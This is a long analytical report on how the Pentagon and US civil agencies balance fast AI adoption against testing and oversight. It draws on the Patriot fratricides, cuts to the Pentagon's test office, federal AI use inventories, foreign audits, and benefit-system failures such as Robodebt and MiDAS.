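During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, American Patriot air defense batteries shot down a British Tornado and, ten days later, a US Navy F/A-18. Three airmen died. A Patriot battery uses radar and software to classify whatever is flying nearby. It can fire with very little human involvement because a ballistic missile can arrive within minutes.

The British board of inquiry found that the software had classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar. The software's criteria were very broad because they covered many such missiles from around the world. The battery queried the plane electronically to see whether it was friendly and got no answer, probably because of a fault in the Tornado's equipment. The crew had practiced on generic threats, not on spotting false alarms. They had about a minute to decide, and they fired.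 The board thought that if they had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the plane as its flight path changed.

The Defense Science Board, a panel that advises the Pentagon, reviewed the Patriot's performance across the whole war. It described crews' operation of the system as largely automatic and found that the Army had "trained [them] to trust the system's software." The panel thought this suited a heavy missile attack, but in Iraq, Patriots engaged nine ballistic missiles while the coalition flew some 41,000 sorties. In Kane and Chaudhry's summary of the finding, operators had no way to question the sensor data once the system's assumptions no longer held. The panel recommended giving operators more control and changing the software, displays and training so that they could use that control.

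This is a hard case because nobody involved was indifferent to the pilots. A crew that held its fire against a real anti-radiation missile might have died, and the panel judged that the Patriots had almost certainly stopped all nine ballistic missiles. But setting the system to fire quickly moves danger from the soldiers on the ground to the pilots overhead. The designers and trainers had decided how much danger to move long before the war, with a different war in mind, and the crew then had a minute to decide whether to fire.

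The first shootdown also did not prevent the second, in which the software this time mistook the plane for a ballistic missile. People can learn from one failure and still miss a related one. Kane and Chaudhry add that the Patriot did one narrow job and had been tested for decades, neither of which is true of the language models the Pentagon now uses.

### Which risk the Pentagon wants to take

In a November 2025 speech, Hegseth said, "We mean to increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk," according to Military Times' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026). Acquisition risk is the chance that a purchase wastes money, runs late or fails. Operational risk is the chance that a mission fails or that people die. Put this way, the trade is a good one, because the department would accept more failed projects so that fewer soldiers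 go without equipment they need.

The trade works only if any projects that fail do so before soldiers depend on them. If the department saves time by skipping the trial in which a product would have failed, the product will fail in the field instead, and acquisition risk becomes operational risk. Hegseth's later speech on AI blurred the distinction further. According to Air University, he called barriers such as test and evaluation "operational risks."

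The January strategy instructs officials to approach trade-offs between risks "as if we were at war." It includes no instruction to state who would bear each risk. The Barrier Removal Board can't waive statutes, so weapons must still undergo the field testing in realistic combat conditions that the law requires. But the department's principles for Responsible AI are based on a memo, so the board could presumably waive them.

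Some of these waivers are surely sensible. Even Kane and Chaudhry, who are critical of the strategy, think that many of the barriers the Pentagon has removed were long overdue to go. The danger, as Vaughan described, is that a waiver granted for one urgent case becomes the usual practice. Congress has a partial remedy for autonomous weapons, where the deputy secretary can waive the normal reviews in an emergency. According to *The NDAA*, an analysis of the annual defense policy act by Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026), the Pentagon must now notify Congress in writing within 30 days of any such waiver, giving the reason, a description of the system, and how long it expects the waiver to last.

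The Barrier Removal Board could keep the same kind of record for every test it waives, and add what happened afterward. Giving each waiver an expiry date would help most, because someone would then have to look at the original requirement and decide again whether the exception still made sense.

A department that tolerated failed projects would say which ones had failed. The strategy called for initial demonstrations of its seven leading projects within six months. Kane and Chaudhry report that the July deadline passed without any demonstrations, and that by mid-August the department had said nothing about the projects' status.

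### The test office after May 2025

Congress created the Pentagon's operational test office in 1983, after scandals over weapons such as the M-16. Its staff don't work for the services that want the weapons, and its director reports to the secretary and to Congress. On May 27, 2025, Secretary Hegseth ordered the office to shrink to 30 civilians and 15 military personnel. In the Department of Defense's *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* (2025), he wrote that an internal review had found redundant and "non-statutory" functions that slowed the delivery of weapons. He also ordered the office's contractor support to end within seven days and expected to save more than $300 million a year.

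How big the cut was depends on what one counts. Military Times' *Hegseth directs reorg of Pentagon testing office, appoints new leader* (2025) put the staff beforehand at 94, military included, so a new total of 45 would be a cut of about half. The office had authority for 126 civilian positions, of which 106 were filled, according to Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026). Measured against those 126, the cut was about three quarters. GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) breaks the civilian positions down by area, with a lower starting total than the other accounts give:

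| Area | May 2025 | June 2025 | January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Front office | 17 | 7 | 7 |
| Air | 14 | 4 | 6 |
| Naval | 15 | 6 | 8 |
| Space and strategic | 14 | 3 | 9 |
| Land | 19 | 4 | 5 |
| Cyber | 10 | 5 | 9 |
| Unassigned | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 89 | 30 | 45 |

The office has therefore regained some people, mostly in cyber and space. Land warfare still has only about a quarter of its former positions. The reorganization also abolished the directorate for emerging technologies, where one might have looked for AI expertise.

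The number of programs that the office oversees fell from 265 in fiscal 2024 to 173 in 2025, after four years in which it never dropped below 237. Some programs left oversight because their testing was complete or because the department had canceled or merged them. The office decided that others no longer needed oversight, and outsiders can't easily tell how much the lack of staff influenced that decision. Even with fewer programs to oversee, each position went from covering two or three to nearly six in June 2025 and about four the following January.

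Staff told GAO that they had taken on more programs, some in fields they didn't know. For about two months they also lost access to test data that a contractor managed. Deputy directors used to rank roughly equal to two-star generals. Lower-ranking staff now do that job and may find it harder to tell a general that his program has failed a test.

GAO concluded that the cuts had reduced the office's capacity for oversight, but it reported no case of a faulty weapon reaching troops as a result. The lack of reported cases supports the department only weakly, because a smaller test office finds fewer faults even when just as many exist, and serious ones may take years to appear.

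The public will also have less information. In an August 2026 letter to Hegseth, members of the armed services committees complained that all of the test office's unclassified annual reports had disappeared from its website (Senator Warren's office, 2026). In *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns*, Terrill (2026) reports that the department argues the cuts save money, while critics warn they could lead to costly mistakes. The promised savings of $300 million are about half a percent of the $54 billion that the department requested for its autonomous warfare group alone.

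The same leaders pushed for speed and cut the testing staff, citing speed as one reason. This is the clearest sign so far that fast adoption and oversight can compete, though it doesn't show that they must. Saving money was another motive, the cut came seven months before the AI strategy, and most of the office's work concerned ships, aircraft and missiles. Kane and Chaudhry write that the office has not adapted its methods to general-purpose models that change every few months, so a larger staff might not have tested them well either. The leaders could have retrained the staff instead of cutting it.

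### What Congress ordered

Congress has tried to fill part of the gap. The defense act it passed in December 2025 calls for three new bodies:

- a task force to set up "sandboxes," isolated computer systems where staff can try out AI safely, by April 1, 2026
- a steering committee of senior officials to write policy on the most advanced AI, also by April 1
- a team to develop a standard way of assessing the department's AI models, by June 1

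According to Kane and Chaudhry, all three were still missing in August. Basumallik and colleagues are more cautious. They found no public information, as of June 30, on whether the steering committee existed, and they point out that the law doesn't require the department to announce it. But the department must brief the defense committees once it has set up the assessment team, so some members of Congress may know more than the public.

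The assessment team would be slow even if it started on time. The U.S. Congress's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1533 ("Artificial intelligence model assessment and oversight")* (2025) sets a deadline of June 2027 for the team's framework and January 2028 for its assessments. If each vendor released a new model every three months, it would release about eight between the law's passage and January 2028, and the Pentagon wants each model in use within a month of its release.

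The team isn't very independent either. It is headed by the department's chief AI officer, who also leads adoption, and its stated purpose includes enabling "rapid development or procurement." The operational test office is not a required member, though the secretary may add it. The assessments cover only systems with at least 500 users a year. Basumallik and colleagues worry that some of the most powerful systems will have fewer users than that, and a targeting tool for a cell of 20 people could matter more than a chatbot for 20,000. The steering committee gets no staff or budget of its own.

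### Delay also costs lives

Defenders of the Pentagon's approach can point to deaths caused by caution. During the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan, troops urgently asked for vehicles that could survive roadside bombs. The military took years to deliver them, and Steckler writes that hundreds of soldiers and marines died because of the delay. Nobody had to accept those deaths in writing, which is partly why bureaucracies are so comfortable with delay.

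Ukraine has cut the time it takes to test and approve drones and other unmanned systems from one or two years to as little as two weeks, and few people would tell it to return to the slower process. A country fighting for its survival can reasonably accept equipment that sometimes fails.

A made-up example shows when each side is right. Suppose a new air defense system has an 80 percent chance of working, which would save four lives a month, and a 20 percent chance of having a hidden fault that would make it fire at friendly aircraft and kill ten people a month. Assume a test always finds the fault, and the military then drops the system.

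| What the military does | Expected lives saved in the first 12 months |
|---|---|
| Fields it now, and nobody traces the deaths to the fault | 14.4 |
| Fields it now, and users find any fault after one month | 36.4 |
| Tests for one month, then fields it | 35.2 |
| Tests for nine months, then fields it | 9.6 |

The defenders are right that the nine-month test is worse than no test. They are also right to skip the test if users will quickly notice the fault, as Ukrainian soldiers do when a cheap drone crashes. But if the fault would stay hidden, a one-month test saves more than twice as many lives as immediate use.

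Steckler similarly thinks that field trials by users may be enough for cheap, simple systems, but that complex ones need closer scrutiny. To modernize the Pentagon's testing, he would hire people to attack AI systems as an enemy would, by fooling their sensors or corrupting their training data. He would expand simulators and test ranges, and give troops an anonymous way to report systems that don't work. He gives grim examples of both delay and haste. In a case of haste, the B-29 bomber went into production before its tests were complete, and more of the planes were lost to engine trouble than to the enemy.

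In December 2025 GAO made much the same recommendations, including bringing testers in early, testing repeatedly as a design changes, and using detailed computer models of weapons. The department fully agreed with seven of the 13 recommendations, partly agreed with five, and rejected one. According to the letter from Senator Warren's office, it had carried out none of the 13 by August 2026.

### What a short trial can find

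A trial can reveal more if it covers more decisions. If a fault affects one decision in 1,000, at random, the chance that it appears at least once in n trial decisions is 1 − 0.999ⁿ. The second column of the table assumes that testers recognize every fault they see, and the third assumes that they recognize only half.

| Decisions in the trial | Chance of catching the fault if testers recognize all cases | If they recognize half |
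|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10% | 5% |
| 500 | 39% | 22% |
| 1,000 | 63% | 39% |
| 3,000 | 95% | 78% |
| 6,000 | 99.8% | 95% |

A trial of 500 decisions will therefore probably miss the fault. If the military then uses the system for 5,000 decisions a day, the number of targets Maven can process daily, it should expect about five such errors on the first day. The third column shows why competent testers are worth paying for. Testers who overlook half of the faults need twice as many decisions to learn the same thing.

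A large trial need not take long. Software can process 3,000 stored images in far less than a day. If a person needs ten minutes to check each result, checking them all takes 500 hours, or a little over six working days for ten people. An agency in a hurry has time for that if it already has the ten people and 3,000 images with known answers.

Adding more decisions to a trial doesn't help reveal a fault if the trial leaves out the conditions that cause it. The Pentagon bought Switchblade drones fairly quickly, and Steckler reports that limits in their early testing left the drones unprepared for electronic jamming in Ukraine. More test flights without jamming would not have revealed the problem.

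Some faults are too rare for any trial to detect reliably. Patriots shot down two friendly planes in about 41,000 sorties. If we treat that very roughly as a rate of one in 20,500, a trial would have needed more than 61,000 sorties for a 95 percent chance of seeing it happen at least once. The Defense Science Board similarly argued that with so many batteries and flights, even a very unlikely failure could be expected to kill someone. Only real use is extensive enough to expose such faults, so somebody has to count the errors while the system runs and be able to stop it after the first one.

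## Do the agencies that use the most AI report the most safeguards?

The American civil agencies that use the most AI did not report the most safeguards in the 2025 inventory. Agencies have to state publicly whether they test and monitor their riskiest AI systems, so outsiders can compare heavy users with light ones. The result is only weak evidence against the idea that the capacity to adopt AI quickly brings the capacity to oversee it, because the inventory measures both use and safeguards poorly.

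### What the budget office requires

As director of the Office of Management and Budget, Russell Vought set the current rules in *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), a memorandum usually called M-25-21. It directs agencies to adopt AI faster and to protect the public from AI's worst mistakes.

The protections apply only to high-impact AI, meaning systems whose output is "a principal basis" for decisions about people's rights or safety, or about their access to housing, credit or government services. The memo lists uses that officials must presume to be high-impact, such as diagnosing patients, identifying criminal suspects, detecting benefit fraud and screening job applicants. Officials can decide that a listed use doesn't meet the definition, but they must explain why in writing to the agency's chief AI officer.

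For each high-impact use, the agency must do seven things:

- test the system before deploying it
- assess its likely effects, with a review by someone in the agency who didn't help develop it and a signature from whoever accepts the risk
- monitor it for faults and harm
- train and assess the people who operate it
- provide human oversight and, where practicable, a fail-safe
- give people affected by its decisions a timely human review and a chance to appeal, where appropriate
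- invite feedback from users and the public

This is a decent list, but it sets no minimum time for a review and is weak on testing. An agency without access to the vendor's model may send test data to the vendor and accept the results, in which case the vendor is evaluating its own product.

Small, short pilots are exempt if the chief AI officer certifies them. The officer can also waive a safeguard for a particular system after determining in writing that the safeguard would increase overall risk or unacceptably impede critical operations. The officer must report each waiver to the budget office within 30 days and recertify it every year. Chief AI officers are also responsible for promoting adoption, which conflicts with their oversight role when they decide whether to grant a waiver.

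Vought gave agencies 365 days, until April 3, 2026, to document the safeguards or safely stop using the system. The Biden administration had asked for much the same practices in March 2024, so most agencies effectively had two years.

### What happened at the deadline

FedScoop questioned 28 agencies for *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready* and reported uneven results. The Department of Veterans Affairs (VA), which has by far the most high-impact uses, filled in the safeguard fields for all 90 it then had deployed. It retired four others or moved them back to development. The Labor Department said it had paused or ended every use that fell short.

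NASA told FedScoop that its one high-impact use had the proper guardrails, but reported in its own inventory that neither the monitoring procedures nor the independent review was complete. The State Department retired one high-impact use and gave no information about appeals for the other two. The Energy Department reclassified both of its deployed high-impact uses, Microsoft Copilot products at a national laboratory, as not high-impact. This may well have been correct, since an office assistant rarely decides anyone's rights, but it also ended the obligation to apply high-impact safeguards to those products.

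The Departments of Transportation, Commerce, Health and Human Services, Justice, and Homeland Security had posted no update. Transportation's missing update is surprising because six months earlier the department had described one of the most thorough review processes in government, with an expert committee on safety and rights and a database for tracking high-impact uses, according to FedScoop's *Here's how federal agencies say they're tackling AI use under Trump* (2025).

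The Justice Department had said in its inventory that its safeguards were underway. Hansen reported for the trade site MeriTalk that the FBI, which is part of the department, went from 19 listed AI uses to 50 in a year and had not finished the impact assessment for any of its nine high-impact uses. All nine were already deployed, according to Biometric Update's *FBI's AI biometrics boom is accelerating but paperwork isn't keeping up*. This comparison goes against the idea that adoption brings oversight with it, but it covers only one year, and the FBI may have tested the systems without completing the forms.

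Homeland Security filled in most of its safeguard fields in July 2026, three months late, but the same update removed some information, according to FedScoop's *Homeland Security's updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* (2026). Customs and Border Protection downgraded a system that checks travelers' identities and deleted its safeguard entries without giving a reason for the downgrade. Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) moved a license plate reader back to "pilot," a status that can exempt it from the safeguards, although the tool had been in operation since September 2025. ICE also revealed that it had been using a translation tool in operations since June 2025, a year before the public inventory showed it as deployed.

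The department also retired several tools, including ICE's "Hurricane Score," which rated noncitizens from one to five on how likely they were to abscond. ICE had used it since 2019, and it is not publicly known whether the agency dropped it because the scores were wrong.

Agencies mostly reported safeguards when a deadline forced them to. VA, Labor and Homeland Security all added information around or after April 2026, though none had suddenly improved at adopting AI that spring. This fits the view that oversight comes more from outside rules than from adoption. However, some of the agencies may have already had the safeguards and documented them only because of the deadline.

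### How many uses there are

News reports disagree about the size of the 2025 inventory's growth, mostly because they start from different totals for 2024.

| | Starting from the early 2024 count | Starting from the later 2024 count |
|---|---|---|
| Uses in 2024 | 1,757 | about 2,133 |
| Uses in 2025 | 3,611 | 3,611 |
| Growth | 105% | 69% |

Government Executive's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026) uses the first total. ExecutiveGov's *Federal AI Use Cases Surge Past 3,600 as Agencies Scale Adoption* gives the second, which also produces the 69 percent that Brookings reports. The later count is better because it is more complete. The number of high-risk uses in 2024 differs for the same reason. Gizmodo's *Federal Agencies Lack Critical Information About Some of Their Riskiest AI Systems* reports 227 from the early count, while Brookings reports 351 from the later one.

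Sources also differ on the number of agencies. Government Executive counts 56 that submitted something, and Brookings counts 41 that documented individual uses. The difference is probably agencies that had nothing to list individually. Under OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025), agencies don't have to list ordinary commercial products individually unless the products are high-impact, and can instead certify that they use them.

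That exception matters a good deal for measuring adoption. More than three quarters of the largest agencies have given a major chatbot to at least 10,000 employees, a budget office official said in FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*. An agency can therefore give AI to all its employees without adding to its list of individual uses.

Some of the reported growth also came from changes in what agencies counted. NASA went from reporting 18 uses to 425, and its spokeswoman attributed the jump to a change in what it reported, mainly research projects it had previously left out. Without NASA, the government's total grew by about 51 percent. Energy's list grew by 330 percent, but it has also gone up and down over the years as the department changed which research it included.

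Even the count for one department depends on which uses are included. VA listed 367 uses, but MeriTalk notes that 72 of them were retired and only 138 were deployed. The full list has 215 high-impact tools at VA, while The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) counted 174 in development or operation, and the difference is probably due to retired tools.

### Five agencies side by side

According to AI Analytics' *The Federal AI Use Case Inventory*, which reorganizes the budget office's data file, agencies across the government reported few safeguards for their 445 high-impact uses. They reported established pre-deployment testing for 45 (10 percent), monitoring for 40 (9 percent) and an appeal process for 16 (4 percent). They left each of these fields blank for about 71 percent of the uses.

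Only appeals can be compared across the five agencies with some precision. AI Analytics' *The vendor field, exactly as agencies reported it* lists the appeal status of the 115 high-impact uses for which agencies named a vendor. Fourteen of those uses had an established appeal process, with ten at Homeland Security and none at Justice or Energy. The whole file has 16 uses with an established process, so each agency's total can be at most two higher than its count here.

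| Agency | All uses | High-impact uses | High-impact share | Uses with an established appeal process |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Health and Human Services | 447 | 2 | 0.4% | 0 to 2 |
| Veterans Affairs | 367 | 215 | 59% | 0 to 2 (at most 1%) |
| Energy | 340 | 29 | 9% | 0 to 2 (at most 7%) |
| Justice | 314 | 114 | 36% | 0 to 2 (at most 2%) |
| Homeland Security | 238 | 55 | 23% | 10 to 12 (18 to 22%) |

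Homeland Security lists the fewest AI uses of the five agencies but reported the most appeal processes, both in number and as a share of its high-impact uses (excluding Health, which has only two high-impact uses, both still in development). If anything, the table is evidence against the idea that heavy users oversee AI better.

But with VA's own figures, the department could move from near the bottom of the table to the top. In the budget office's file, at most 32 of VA's 215 high-impact uses have anything in the appeals field. By April, VA had filled in that field for 90 deployed uses on its own website, so the file evidently lacks its update. The file also still lists as high-impact the two Energy products that the department had reclassified. Homeland Security later downgraded one of its ten uses with an appeal process and deleted the entry.

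### What a blank field means

A blank can mean that the agency did nothing, that it did the work but didn't record it, or that it wasn't yet required to do the work. The last explanation applies to many of VA's blanks, because more than half of its high-impact uses weren't deployed. Brookings counted only deployed high-impact uses and still found that over 85 percent lacked some of the required information about safeguards.

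A completed field doesn't prove that a safeguard exists either. Agencies describe their own systems, and nobody from outside checks most entries. Agencies also answer the same question differently. Customs and Border Protection and ICE both use Mobile Fortify, an app that compares people's faces and fingerprints with government records. Customs officials entered "not applicable" for its appeal process, while ICE officials wrote that one was in progress, although someone misidentified by the app would presumably want to appeal in either case.

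The inventories have been unreliable from the start. In *The Bureaucratic Challenge to AI Governance* (2023), Lawrence, Cui and Ho of Stanford University looked for public evidence that the government had carried out 45 requirements from two executive orders and a law on AI, and could verify fewer than 40 percent. Nearly half of the agencies they examined had published no inventory, including some known to use machine learning. GAO then checked the 2022 inventories of 20 agencies and found incomplete or inaccurate data in 15. Two agencies had listed systems they later decided weren't AI.

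Reporting has improved since then, but not every year or at every agency. Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist who worked on the Biden administration's AI policy, told FedScoop that VA gave less detail in 2025 than in 2024 about how it protected veterans. She acknowledged that VA might still be taking the same care without publishing it.

Some safeguards also come from outside the agency that reports them. A VA spokesperson told Nextgov that many of the department's AI uses are medical devices that the FDA had already cleared (*VA accounts for majority of all agencies' safety- and rights-impacting AI*, 2025). If VA reports that such a device was tested, that is largely because of the FDA, which would have required the tests however quickly VA adopted AI.

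### Who decides what is high-impact

The largest distortion comes from agencies' freedom to choose which uses need safeguards. Suppose two agencies each run 100 systems that affect people's rights, and each has properly tested 20 of them. If one labels all 100 as high-impact and the other labels only the 20 it has tested, the first reports a testing rate of 20 percent and the second reports 100 percent, even though both did the same amount of testing and the first labeled its systems more honestly.

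Health and Human Services gives evidence for this worry. It labels two of its 447 uses as high-impact, although it runs public insurance programs and medical research. At VA's rate, it would label about 260. VA treats far more patients directly, so the rates should differ, but probably not by a factor of more than a hundred.

The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) listed four risky uses of AI in 2024, and none of them was labeled high-impact in 2025, according to FedScoop's *Fewer than 1% of HHS's AI uses are 'high impact.'* The department's total number of AI uses grew by 65 percent in the same year. One of the four, a system built with Palantir, extracts information about parents from notices about children separated from them. The department reasoned that the system only extracts facts and that its output is not a principal basis for any decision. But if the system omits a parent's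 name, an official may not know whom to look for. Another of the four would use generative AI for the initial scoring of essays from nursing scholarship applicants.

Most agencies were more consistent. Brookings matched more than 1,000 uses across the two years and found that 85 percent of those flagged as risky in 2024 (175 uses) were still labeled high-impact in 2025. Agencies downgraded the other 32, including nine that the Justice Department uses for law enforcement, and upgraded eight. For more than half of the downgrades, the agency said the system was not the principal basis for a decision.

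Reclassifying a system is also easier than getting a waiver. An agency must report a waiver to the budget office within 30 days and recertify it every year. To rule that a system isn't high-impact, the agency must write an explanation and show it to the budget office on request. Agencies must publish summaries of both, but the ones FedScoop found were often only a sentence or two long. The 2025 inventory lists 110 uses that agencies presumed were high-impact and then ruled were not. Waivers are so rare that the main example FedScoop found in April was for an Energy Department search tool that wasn't high-impact in the first place.

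In August 2026 the Office of Personnel Management, which oversees federal hiring, widened this route by telling agencies that AI for evaluating job applicants is usually not high-impact, according to FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use* (2026). It reasoned that when an official independently reviews the data and logic before adopting the AI's work, that review is the real basis for the decision. An official at the office said the memo was meant to help "overly cautious" agencies.

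This is a fair argument if the review is independent. But in experiments, people who check a machine's advice often follow it even when it is bad, and a manager with 400 applications and an AI ranking may read only the top 20. Once a hiring tool is exempt, the agency doesn't have to test or monitor it, so nobody is required to find out whether the official's review made any difference. Under Vought's memo, a tool can be labeled high-impact whether or not a person oversees the decision.

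Some agencies may not have the reviewers. In October 2026, an IT official at the Agriculture Department called keeping a human in the loop "untenable" because of cuts (Will, 2026, *Keeping a human in the AI loop is 'untenable' due to cuts*). An exemption that depends on careful human review is worth least in an agency that adopted AI to make up for lost staff.

### What auditors found abroad

Other countries have had the same trouble with registers, and some have sent auditors to examine the systems themselves. In *An Audit of 9 Algorithms used by the Dutch Government* (2022), the Netherlands Court of Audit checked nine algorithms against a set of basic requirements and found that three met them all. It could determine this because it examined how each agency managed its algorithm instead of relying on completed forms.

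Two years later, for *Focus on AI in central government* (2024), the Court asked 70 Dutch government organizations what AI they were using or trying out. They named 433 systems, but only about 5 percent appeared in the public algorithm register. The organizations had not assessed the risks of more than half the systems in use.

Britain's register was even sparser. The House of Commons Public Accounts Committee reported in March 2025 that the government had published only 33 records under its algorithmic transparency standard by January.

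The Australian Taxation Office, a large organization with long experience of data analysis, is probably the most useful foreign case for this question. In *Governance of Artificial Intelligence at the Australian Taxation Office* (2025), the country's National Audit Office reported that the tax office had 43 AI models in production in 2024 and had not completed a data ethics assessment for about three quarters of them. Having the staff and skills to deploy these models had not led the tax office to finish its own checks.

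These audits come from countries with different rules, and none compares fast adopters with slow ones. But they all show that an organization can run AI at scale without knowing the risks, and that an outside auditor can discover this.

### Size and speed

The Federation of American Scientists argues that well-funded agencies can build the safeguards the current rules call for, while smaller ones may struggle. This is plausible, since a small agency may have no one to spare for testing. VA's performance at the deadline supports the argument, but Justice and Homeland Security missed the deadline even though they are also very large.

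Large agencies list more AI uses than small ones, but small agencies provide too little evidence to tell whether large ones also have better safeguards. Brookings found that the 11 small agencies that took part in 2025 listed 60 uses in total, and few of those were high-impact. The National Credit Union Administration, which supervises credit unions, labeled five of its six uses as high-impact, a more cautious choice than almost any large department made. It left the appeals field blank for the three uses whose vendors it named, all financial modeling tools.

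Agency size can also make fast adoption look better than it is. In this invented example, agencies that adopt AI quickly test a smaller share of their uses than slower agencies of the same size.

| | Fast adopters | Slow adopters |
|---|---|---|
| Large agencies | 8 agencies, each testing 60% of its uses | 2 agencies, each testing 70% |
| Small agencies | 2 agencies, each testing 20% | 8 agencies, each testing 30% |
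| Average of all ten | 52% | 38% |

Fast adoption lowers the testing rate by ten percentage points among both large and small agencies. Yet fast adopters' average rate is 14 points higher than slow adopters', because most fast adopters are large, and large agencies test more. Someone who looked only at the averages in the bottom row would wrongly conclude that governments should adopt AI faster.

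To separate the effects of speed and resources, a researcher would have to compare agencies that have similar budgets and staff but adopt AI at different speeds. Parts of a single department would suit this comparison because they share rules, lawyers and a deadline. A researcher could compare the FBI with the Bureau of Prisons, for example, which are both in the Justice Department. The researcher would also need to measure speed directly, perhaps by counting the days between signing a contract and regular use, because the length of an agency's list of AI uses depends so much on what it chooses to report.

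The inventory would need to be improved first. Some agencies don't give each use a permanent identification number, so a renamed system can look like one retirement and one new adoption. GAO has recommended that Homeland Security add steps to verify its entries, which would be sensible for every agency. The best improvement would be for outside auditors to pick perhaps 50 deployed systems at random from each large department, judge independently which are high-impact, and ask to see the test results. They should sample from contracts and software records as well as the inventory, or they will miss systems that an agency forgot to list.

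## What records of government AI failures show

The inventories list the safeguards that agencies claim to have. Records of failures can show what happened to people when safeguards were missing, but they cover only the failures that somebody found. In the best-documented cases, much of the harm came after officials had been warned but kept making decisions that people had little chance of contesting. A rushed rollout was clearly part of the problem in only some of these cases.

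### Who keeps the records

A nonprofit runs the AI Incident Database, a public collection of cases. Anyone can submit a case, and the database's editors decide what to include. An incident in the database is an alleged harm or near harm to people, property or the environment that involves an AI system. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, has a monitor that searches the news automatically. The monitor separates incidents, in which AI contributed to harm, from hazards, in which it plausibly could have.

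Both collections depend heavily on the press, so a wrong benefit decision that no reporter hears about is unlikely to appear in either. The entries also vary in quality. One write-up in the AI Incident Database links an AI tool at the Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) to canceled contracts and damage to research and care. ProPublica, the news organization that examined the tool, had established only that VA later canceled at least two dozen of the contracts on the tool's list, not that the list was the reason.

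Official investigators can see much more. Inspectors general, who work inside American agencies with legally protected independence, can demand internal documents, as can national auditors such as GAO. A public inquiry can make ministers testify under oath, though usually years after the damage. Courts can stop a practice, but only after someone sues. None of these bodies examines every AI system, and they often choose a case because someone has complained.

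Governments mostly don't require their agencies to report AI failures as such. American agencies must tell Congress about a major cybersecurity incident within seven days, but the budget office's safeguards for high-impact AI include no similar duty to publish a failure. The EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems, which can include public bodies that build their own, to report serious incidents to national authorities. Serious incidents include deaths and breaches of the laws that protect fundamental rights, but not ordinary wrong decisions.

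### Why a better overseer can look worse

Suppose agency A has ten AI failures in a year and detects 80 percent of them, while agency B has twenty and detects 20 percent.

| | Agency A | Agency B |
|---|---|---|
| Actual failures | 10 | 20 |
| Share detected | 80% | 20% |
| Failures on record | 8 | 4 |
| Failures nobody knows about | 2 | 16 |

Agency A has half as many failures as Agency B but finds four times the share of them, so it records twice as many. If a newspaper ranked the agencies by recorded failures, B would come out ahead because it finds a smaller share of its failures, and A's leaders might conclude that they should look less.

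An outside auditor can estimate how many failures are missing from an agency's records by searching separately and counting how many of the failures she finds are already on record. Suppose agency A has recorded 8 of its 10 failures, agency B has recorded 4 of its 20, and the auditor finds half of the failures at each. She finds 5 at A, 4 of them on record, and 10 at B, 2 of them on record. Multiplying the agency's count by hers and dividing by the number that both found gives 8 × 5 ÷ 4 = 10 failures at A and 4 × 10 ÷ 2 = 20 at B, which are the true totals.

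Biologists count fish in a lake in much the same way. The method assumes that the two searches are independent. If the auditor and the agency both find the obvious failures and both miss the subtle ones, their findings will overlap too much and the estimate will be too low.

### Three systems that sent people debts

The largest documented failures come from benefit systems in Australia, Michigan and the Netherlands, and two of the three used no machine learning.

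Australia's Robodebt scheme used simple arithmetic. Welfare payments there depend on what a person earns in each two-week period, but the tax office supplied only annual income. The scheme divided the annual figure by 26 and compared the result with what the person had reported. Suppose a woman earned A$26,000 in the first half of a year, lost her job, and claimed benefits for the second half, correctly reporting no income. The scheme would treat her as having earned A$1,000 in every period, including the thirteen in which she had earned nothing, and the government would demand money back unless she could produce old payslips.

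Staff had previously checked such discrepancies themselves, for example by contacting employers. Under Robodebt, the person who received the letter had to disprove the debt. Cases rose from about 20,000 a year to about 20,000 a week at the peak.

Michigan's unemployment agency made a similar mistake with MiDAS, which it launched in October 2013 to detect fraud. MiDAS could spread a worker's pay for a quarter evenly across the weeks and treat a mismatch with her own reports as a sign of fraud. It then sent questions, often to an online account she had stopped checking after finding a job. If she didn't reply in time, the system could find her guilty of fraud without any staff reviewing the case. The penalty was up to four times the disputed amount, plus interest.

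The state later reviewed 62,784 of these fraud findings:

| How the agency had reached the finding | Findings reviewed | Share reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Computer alone | 40,195 | 85% |
| Some human involvement | 22,589 | 44% |

About 44,000 of the findings were therefore wrong. Cases with human involvement had a much lower error rate, but staff may have handled different kinds of cases, so the difference doesn't measure how much they helped. Even their 44 percent error rate is far too high for accusations of fraud, so adding a person to every case would not have been enough on its own.

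The Dutch childcare benefits scandal only partly involved machine learning. From 2013 the tax administration used a self-learning model to score applications for childcare allowances, and staff checked those with high scores. The Dutch data protection authority found that the model had used Dutch citizenship or the lack of it as a risk indicator for more than two years, and ruled this use unlawful. Separately, investigators who suspected a childcare agency of fraud treated its customers as suspects too.

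The tax administration ruined families by how it treated them after they came under suspicion. It applied the law as all or nothing, so a parent who couldn't prove that she had paid a small part of the cost could have to repay the allowance for a whole year. Some owed tens of thousands of euros. Even a perfectly accurate model would still have sent honest parents who had made small mistakes into this process. In its 2020 report, *Unprecedented Injustice*, the parliamentary committee that investigated the scandal criticized ministers, parliament and the courts as well as the tax administration.

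### Who knew, and when

In late 2014, before Australia's Robodebt scheme began, government lawyers advised that income averaging was not a lawful way to calculate these debts without a change in the law. The Cabinet approved the scheme in 2015 without being told this, according to the royal commission that reported in 2023. Recipients and journalists complained loudly from the end of 2016. In 2017 Terry Carney, a member of the appeals tribunal, ruled several times that debts calculated this way had no legal basis. The department didn't change the scheme or challenge his rulings in court, where a loss would have bound it in other cases. Because the rulings were not public, other recipients couldn't use them.

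Robodebt had an appeal process, and it gave the right answer. An agency with such a process could truthfully report it in an inventory. But Australia had no rule requiring anyone to examine all the similar cases after the government lost one. The government stopped relying on income averaging alone in November 2019, shortly before it conceded a test case in the Federal Court.

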